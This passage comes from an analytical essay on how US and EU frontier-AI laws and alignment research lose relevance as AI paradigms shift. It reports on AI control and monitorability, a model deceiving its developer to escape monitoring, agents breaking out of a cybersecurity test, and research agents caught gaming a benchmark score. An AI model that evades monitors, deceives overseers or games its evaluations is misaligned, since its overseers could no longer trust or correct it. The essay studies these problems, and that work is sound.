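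The fact that the order lasted nearly 15 months is therefore no evidence of how long a 10^26 reporting rule stays useful. A better measure is the ten months from the signing to o1, when the link between training compute and capability weakened. Even then, the rule would still have been somewhat useful, because the models trained with the most compute were still among the most capable.

### What counts as training

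California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, kept the 10^26 threshold and added a cost threshold. In AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million would buy about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, so the cost threshold was the stricter of the two. If the cost of computing halves every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.9×10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years. The bill adjusted the $100 million only for inflation, so the amount of compute a model needed to be covered would have risen automatically as computing got cheaper.

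The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model by "exposing it to additional data" and did not mention reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data.

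Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1×10^26. The fine-tuning test would not apply, because the pretrained model was never a covered model. Cost conditions aside, SB 1047 would then cover the finished model only if a court counted reinforcement learning as part of how the model was "trained".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released o1. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The veto is harder to classify than Trump's revocation. Newsom's objection was technical, and reasoning models soon strengthened it. But the legislature had passed the bill before o1 was released, and the bill never became law, so no existing rule went out of date.

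Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 has no cost condition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the 10^26 total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. SB 53 clearly covers the model in the example.

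The timing suggests that reasoning models prompted the change, but the legislature did not say so. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention neither reasoning nor inference, and developers had used reinforcement learning for RLHF long before o1. The change fixes only part of the problem, because every FLOP still counts the same and inference compute doesn't count. Ansari found that the executive order also omits inference compute.

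New York and Illinois copied California's wording, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three states "materially identical". All three laws leave unclear who is responsible for a model that somebody else has modified. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, the original developer would not have been responsible as a frontier developer for an outsider's modified version, and the outsider would have been responsible only if it met the definition itself. The enacted law omits this passage. A company that downloads a model above the 10^26 threshold and trains it a little further therefore has to guess whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward its own total.

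### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had an explicit rule for distilled models, which are more capable than their own training compute suggests. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for distilled models was effectively lower than the European one.

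New York has since removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. She signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article, and its replacement does not mention distillation.

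| Instrument | Which models | Which companies have the heaviest duties | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26 | No separate test | No clause |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Above 10^26 and $100 million | No separate test | No clause |
| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | Above 10^26 and $100 million | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Covered above $5 million |
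| SB 53 (2025), amended RAISE Act and SB 315 (2026) | Above 10^26 | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | No clause |

New York dropped the only clause on distillation in any of these instruments when it matched California's definition, which spares companies from working out two. This was also a repeal, though on a smaller scale than the executive order's, and developers were still distilling models. The loss is smaller than it appears because the original heavy duties applied only to developers that had already spent $100 million on compute, so a start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have escaped them anyway.

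### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 is a "frontier developer" and has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, are "large frontier developers". They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. In all three states, the fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to the large developers, so in practice developers with less revenue have little to fear from the attorney general.

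The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. A start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training but has not yet sold anything would have been a large developer under the first test but is not one under the second. Revenue is easier to check than compute spending, but it is a weaker indicator of what a company is building.

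The revenue test does help with the growing number of models above the threshold, because small companies that cross it as computing gets cheaper will have only the lighter duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

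In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. The rules would apply to a company based on, for example, how much it spends on AI research and development. They argued that the compute behind any one model has become a poor guide to its risks, partly because of reasoning models, and that many dangers come from what a company does across all its models, including how it protects them from theft and uses them internally. Banking regulation works in a similar way, since supervisors examine a bank's controls as a whole and don't license each loan. A rule that covered OpenAI because of its spending would have applied to GPT-5 however little compute its training took.

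The state laws superficially resemble this proposal, but they cover a company only if it meets both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue test just narrows the group selected by compute. If a company with $1 billion in revenue learned to build leading models with 5×10^25 FLOP each and had never trained a larger one, it would have no obligations under any of the three laws, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would still apply.

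Company regulation could miss a small firm that builds a dangerous system. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A compute threshold would miss most such firms too, since a firm that can't afford a large research budget usually can't afford 10^26 FLOP either. Catching them would take tests of what their models can do, or rules for whoever uses the models. This gap is a reason not to rely on company regulation alone, but it gives little reason to prefer the 10^26 threshold.

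Regulating companies relies on the assumption that the most dangerous AI will keep coming from organisations with a great deal of money. Distillation and cheaper training could make that false. So far the assumption has held through ChatGPT, o1 and Astra, and it has held up better than the idea that models can be ranked by training compute.

### Who can change the figure

From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute figures for the bill's threshold by regulation. If the agency did nothing, the old figures would have stayed in place. Inside Global Tech points out that the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts.

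SB 53 replaced this power with a duty to make recommendations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of new technology. The legislature must then pass any change. The European Commission can make comparable changes itself through delegated acts, so this part of the Californian law is harder to update than its European counterpart.

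The first recommendations are due almost 28 months after o1. SB 53's criteria also favor keeping a compute threshold. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A FLOP count does well on the first two criteria and could do well on the third. A capability test does badly on the first, because a company can't test a model before training it. Company spending or revenue would meet all three fairly well, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would fit the criteria better than capability thresholds would.

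New York's new AI office must start reporting in January 2028 and Illinois's emergency management agency in January 2029, including any updates to the law they recommend. New York's office can also write rules to implement the Act, including extra reporting requirements, but the text doesn't clearly let it change the 10^26 definition.

Registration may make the threshold easier to check in the meantime. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, and both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed. Developers often keep their training compute secret, but the lists will at least show which companies believe they are above the threshold. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's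 annual revenue.

Federal law could end the state thresholds before any technical change does. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't override a state law on its own. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that members of Congress were introducing frontier AI bills. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported. If Congress does pre-empt the state laws, that won't show whether 10^26 was still a sensible figure, just as the repeal of the earlier executive order didn't.

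### Duties that fit any design

The duties themselves are less tied to a way of building AI than the threshold that triggers them.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

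A framework is a company's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The laws list the topics it must cover but let the company choose the methods and danger levels, so a new kind of model requires a new version of the framework but no new statute. The topics include risk from internal use, such as models evading oversight. California enacted this requirement more than nine months before the attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules for unreleased models.

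The same flexibility lets a company weaken its framework. SB 53 only requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If the framework included a promise to pause development, the company could withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its own promise in February 2026.

The duty to report incidents depends on harm rather than on a model's design, but the law defines those incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law describes as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met any of these requirements. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer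 could argue either way about whether this covers agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test. Reporting this kind of incident also depends on the developer noticing the deception, which gets harder as models write down less of their reasoning. The duty to report would still apply to a model like Astra, but its developer might have less to report.

SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, delayed them until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, and SB 53 as enacted doesn't require them. Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, can have no financial interest in the developer, and needs access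 to people with expertise in frontier safety. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. This check will make sense for any architecture, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

Whistleblower protection relies least on technical assumptions, because an employee can recognise a danger that no threshold covers. It protects only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Under the Illinois provision, they can report only violations of the Act and dangers from frontier models. California's SB 53 lets them report dangers from "foundation models", a broader category with no compute minimum, if their employer has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. They can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a small distilled model, which the rest of SB 53 would leave out.

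## Arguments about which kind of work lasts longer

The parts of American AI law that depend least on how developers build their models, such as whistleblower protection, are also among the most general. Researchers have likewise hoped to make their results last by making them general. But a general principle or rule gives less guidance about any particular system.

### Principles that outlive their proofs

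In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that each symmetry of the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere in space, and energy is conserved because they are the same at all times. Her proof applied only to classical physics, but the principle still held when quantum mechanics replaced the classical foundations. The alignment researcher John Wentworth considers the principle arguably simpler in its quantum form.

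In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022), Wentworth advises other researchers to look for results of this kind. Like Gauthier, he doesn't claim to know what the next paradigm will be. He thinks that general principles help people find it, as the principles of classical physics narrowed the search for quantum mechanics. His example is a theorem that when information passes through a long enough chain of steps, each piece of it either vanishes or survives almost perfectly. He expects some version of this to remain true even if the definitions of "information" and "distance" change.

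Wentworth's cautionary example is Chris Olah's team, which studied the inner workings of image-generating networks and then restarted "from roughly square zero" when transformers took over. He thinks the team should have looked for tools that worked on both image and text models. He also recalls that during his five years at start-ups, programmers replaced most of the code within a year, but knowledge about users kept its value. The gridworld tests likewise stayed useful after the agents they were written for had gone out of use.

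Wentworth predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away, and o1 arrived less than three years later. His test for which work will last is hard to apply. He suggests looking for simplicity and generality but mostly trusts his instincts. Learning from human preferences easily meets both criteria. The theorem on safe interruption also looks simple, but its proof depends on conditions that no language model meets.

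A principle can remain true but stop being reassuring. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues drew some hope about RLHF from a formula that also describes RLVR. Developers have since weakened the penalty in that formula, so the same formula now helps explain how training can reinforce cheating.

Researchers have to choose projects before they know which results will last. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* recommends research to do today that is meant to help developers make future systems safe. One suggestion, checking whether a model's chain of thought faithfully reflects its reasoning, is useful only while models write one. Another is AI control, surrounding a model with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Control depends less on a model's design, though many of its methods assume that the monitor can understand what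 the model does.

### Whether the next paradigm has to come first

Wentworth has disagreed about the value of such work with Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* (2024) includes an uncertain recollection of an early version of their dispute. In that account, Greenblatt thought control could help in the near term, while Wentworth doubted that it would lead to better paradigms. Greenblatt didn't remember the conversation but found it plausible. He said he aimed to get a great deal of useful work out of AIs, and that some of that work might help to align more powerful ones.

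In a longer exchange in 2025, Wentworth thought it obvious that paradigm shifts would invalidate much of today's safety research before superintelligence arrived. Greenblatt expected more continuity. He doubted that new paradigms were needed before people could hand all technical and strategic work to AIs that surpass them at every intellectual task. If those AIs had good enough judgement, they could deal with later shifts themselves, and today's research would need to last only until the handover.

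Wentworth replied that such AIs might produce "slop", his word for work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. An AI could write alignment research that convinces its users and then fails at the next paradigm shift. Only people who already understood what carries over would notice. Greenblatt asked whether the same objection would apply to handing the work to another group of humans. Wentworth said it would depend on the details.

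Greenblatt estimated that careful use of current methods, with a lot of experimentation, could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and possibly well below that. He agreed that AIs doing vast amounts of research would probably lead to new paradigms. It is still disputed whether people can check an AI's judgement without first solving most of the alignment problem themselves.

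The shifts since 2022 give some support to both Wentworth and Greenblatt. They came quickly, as Wentworth expected, but they left RLHF, the gridworlds and part of chain-of-thought monitoring in use, which looks more like the continuity Greenblatt argued for. None of these shifts involved a system capable enough to take over the research, so the hardest part of the argument remains untested.

### Plans that lost their footing in early 2025

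Four months after o1, Alex Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete, "and probably some technical safety strategies too". He named seven developments:

- expectations that AGI would arrive sooner
- the Trump presidency
- the o1 paradigm
- DeepSeek
- the sums going into data centres
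- more use of AI inside companies before release
- the absence of AI risk from mainstream debate

Lintz would heavily discount any plan that needed several years, since AGI might come first. He thought policies designed for a Democratic administration would have to appeal to Republicans. DeepSeek had reproduced o1's method at far lower cost and published most of it, so he put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States instead of about two years. The smaller gap undermined any strategy that relied on a long US lead to allow time to slow down and work on safety. He made only a "small update" against governing AI through compute.

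Of these seven causes, only o1 and DeepSeek's copy of it amount to a paradigm shift. The others include an election and the steady growth in the size of data centres. The post therefore shows that governance plans are fragile, but it is weaker evidence that changes in how developers build AI make these plans outdated faster than alignment research. Lintz also says much less about which technical strategies had become obsolete.

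Lintz expected internal deployment to leave outsiders without access to the best models, which would make jobs at AI companies more important for safety researchers. A commenter disputed several of his conclusions, arguing that open models had come closer to the frontier over the previous year and that researchers at the companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. Lintz accepted that capable open models weakened some of his claims.

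They agreed that regulation should cover models a company uses only internally, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed they were right. Lintz was also right that a national law like SB 1047 was unlikely, but three states have since passed laws with the same compute threshold. He expected work with the EU to become less useful, while another commenter argued that European rules would matter more if the United States regulated less. The European Commission's recent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic fit that second view.

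*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) looks back at the plans that people in AI safety had two years earlier. Companies had weakened their voluntary commitments, and the US administration had opposed or revoked much of what the author had counted as progress. The author also complains that ambitious technical research, such as mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do), had "(largely) not paid out". Research that never produces a usable result has nothing for a paradigm shift to make out of date, so comparing only finished results makes research look better than it is.

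### How lawyers try to keep pace

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) defines the pacing problem as the increasing failure of laws and regulations to keep up with innovation. In *Governing Emerging Technology*, Thierer (2022) argues that this is partly because innovation is fast and complex and partly because regulations are nearly permanent. He recommends "soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary codes, as the second-best option. Soft law is easier to revise, but a company can also revise its own promises when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

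Other scholars dispute the idea that law always lags behind technology. Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) points out that technological change often causes legal problems, but not every technology generates litigation. Her *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, from the same year, gives examples from existing fields of law, such as online commerce in contract law and organ transplants in property law. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* argues that "Law can keep up" and is often far ahead. The AI Act supports both sides, since the Commission quickly asked about less readable reasoning but has not changed the compute threshold.

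*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers respond to each new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with "bespoke but brittle rules". It recommends instead the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case. For example, a duty not to cause harm through carelessness does not depend on a FLOP count that could go out of date. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

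Legislators can get some of the same durability by writing technology-neutral statutes, which describe a harm or a duty without naming the technology. Lawfare quotes Brad Greenberg, who wrote in 2016 that neutrality appeared to protect copyright law from obsolescence but often left it too general to suit new technologies. One article of the AI Act has the same trade-off. Its phrase "high impact capabilities" should outlast its 10^25 figure but is much harder to apply. Vaguer wording also shifts power from the legislature to whoever interprets it. Under the state laws, the interpreters include the companies, which write their own safety frameworks.

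*Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* suggests paying more attention to how, when and why AI changes what people do, alongside the usual focus on particular applications or fields of law. The AI Act's rules for programs that screen job applicants come close to this approach because they are based on an effect on people's lives.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to overcome inertia. Lawfare calls statutes "sticky" because businesses adapt to a law, groups form with an interest in keeping it, and even a badly designed one stays in place. Under SB 53, California's 10^26 threshold will remain if legislators ignore the yearly recommendations, whereas a sunset clause would force them to reconsider it. But opponents could then end the whole law by doing nothing, and sound duties would disappear along with the outdated number.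 Letting only the number expire would be safer, but the law would then need a fallback definition of who owes the duties. Delegated acts need no renewal vote, though they still depend on an official choosing to act.

Legislators could also wait. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) suggests that slow regulation may reflect uncertainty, and compares regulating to a real option, an investment a company can make now or postpone until it knows more. Waiting is useful when nobody agrees on what the law should say. But if a law takes three years to produce results, legislators who wait two years for the technology to settle will see no results for five years, and another paradigm shift may well have happened by then.

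### What automated researchers can repair

Research that goes out of date quickly may still be worth doing if it takes little effort to repair. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up when AI models help to build their successors, and whether models could give alignment researchers the same help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking.

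For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on test questions.

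The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.00. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, which discouraged the agents from neglecting a hard one. A benchmark they never saw tested whether the improvement was general.

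According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on the hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. In total, 28 researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

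Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the agents cost much less. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, while one researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, not the chips for training or the people who built and checked the benchmarks.

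The fixes may also have side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but instruction-following still got worse for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The samples were too small for the check to count these drops as significant. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

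A second experiment was closer to what a developer would need after a paradigm shift. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Neither experiment tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, an important omission because reasoning models go through a lot of that training.

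Repair involves noticing that an assumption has failed, building a test for the problem and finding a fix. The study automates only the search for a fix, and only for faults that people can already measure. A paradigm shift is most damaging when it creates a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Anthropic admits in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment so severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Automated researchers could now work on the problem, which they could not have done before the incidents because there was no test for it.

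The agents also need supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Anthropic is confident in the monitor partly because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to show in its reasoning, and it warns that future models' attempts might not. Cheap repair therefore depends on monitorability, which has been declining. The result also leaves Wentworth's objection largely unanswered, since researchers can use a benchmark to detect bad work on known faults, but not to identify research that will fail at the next shift.

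Similar agents might speed up rule-making by drafting amendments, comparing definitions across states and summarising public comments. The Commission postponed its criteria for designating models because it had other priorities, and more help with drafting might have prevented the delay. Agents could also run the capability tests needed for a designation.

But much of the delay in law has other causes. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 14 months after its adoption, partly to give companies and regulators time to prepare, and faster drafting would not have shortened that period. Legislators also have to agree, and a vote is valuable partly because elected people take responsibility for it. No benchmark can show within 30 minutes whether a law works. Automation will therefore probably speed up technical repairs more than legal ones.

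### An illustration of depreciation over time

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the period that matters. Suppose paradigm shifts come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each destroys a share *d* of a piece of work's remaining value. If the work is worth 1 unit a year at first, its expected value after *t* years is

*V*(*t*) = e^(−λ*dt*)

Suppose also that the work pays off only after a delay *L*, while shifts may already be eroding it. Its total value up to year *T* is then

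(e^(−λ*dL*) − e^(−λ*dT*)) / (λ*d*)

Over all time, the second term disappears. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They use λ = 0.5, or one shift every two years, which is roughly the spacing of ChatGPT, o1 and Astra if Astra counts as a shift. The three-year delay for law is close to the 33 months between ChatGPT and the first European duties for general-purpose models.

| | Research | Law |
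|---|---|---|
| Share lost in each shift (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Delay before it pays off (*L*) | 0.5 years | 3 years |
| Value left when it starts to pay off | 86% | 64% |
| Total over five years | 2.13 | 1.10 |
| Total over all time | 2.87 | 4.25 |

Research produces more value over the first five years because it is useful for four and a half years of that period, while the law is useful for only two. After that, the law's slower decay matters more. About 74% of the law's total value comes after the fifth year, compared with 26% for research. With these numbers, the law catches up in accumulated value after about 9.7 years.

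The five-year figures therefore matter more to anyone who expects AI to take over the research within a few years, or who shares Lintz's short timelines. The all-time figures matter more to someone who expects human institutions to govern AI for decades. The totals can't show whether a unit of law is worth as much as a unit of research. Law also depends on research, since a law with a capability threshold loses force when researchers have no working test. An average *d* hides large differences, such as the one between preference learning, which kept nearly all its value with language models, and the interruption theorem, which lost most of its value. The model also leaves out research that never pays off, laws that politicians repeal and old work that becomes useful again.

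Repair is the most important omission. Suppose that people fully repair the damage from each shift after *r* years. At any moment, the only remaining losses are then from shifts in the last *r* years, and the expected value stops falling and settles at

e^(−λ*dr*)

Deliberative alignment came three months after o1. If research always took that long to repair, it would keep about 93% of its value. By December 2026, the European threshold had gone 27 months after o1 without adjustment. Law with that repair time would keep about 71% of its value, so research would keep more than law over any period. More generally, with these values of *d*, research keeps more of its value whenever its repair takes less than half as long as law's.

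The three-month figure makes research look better than it should, because deliberative alignment was a quick repair and only a partial one. Nobody has extended the interruption theorem to cover today's language models, and the first formula, which assumes no repair, is more accurate for unrepaired results like this one.
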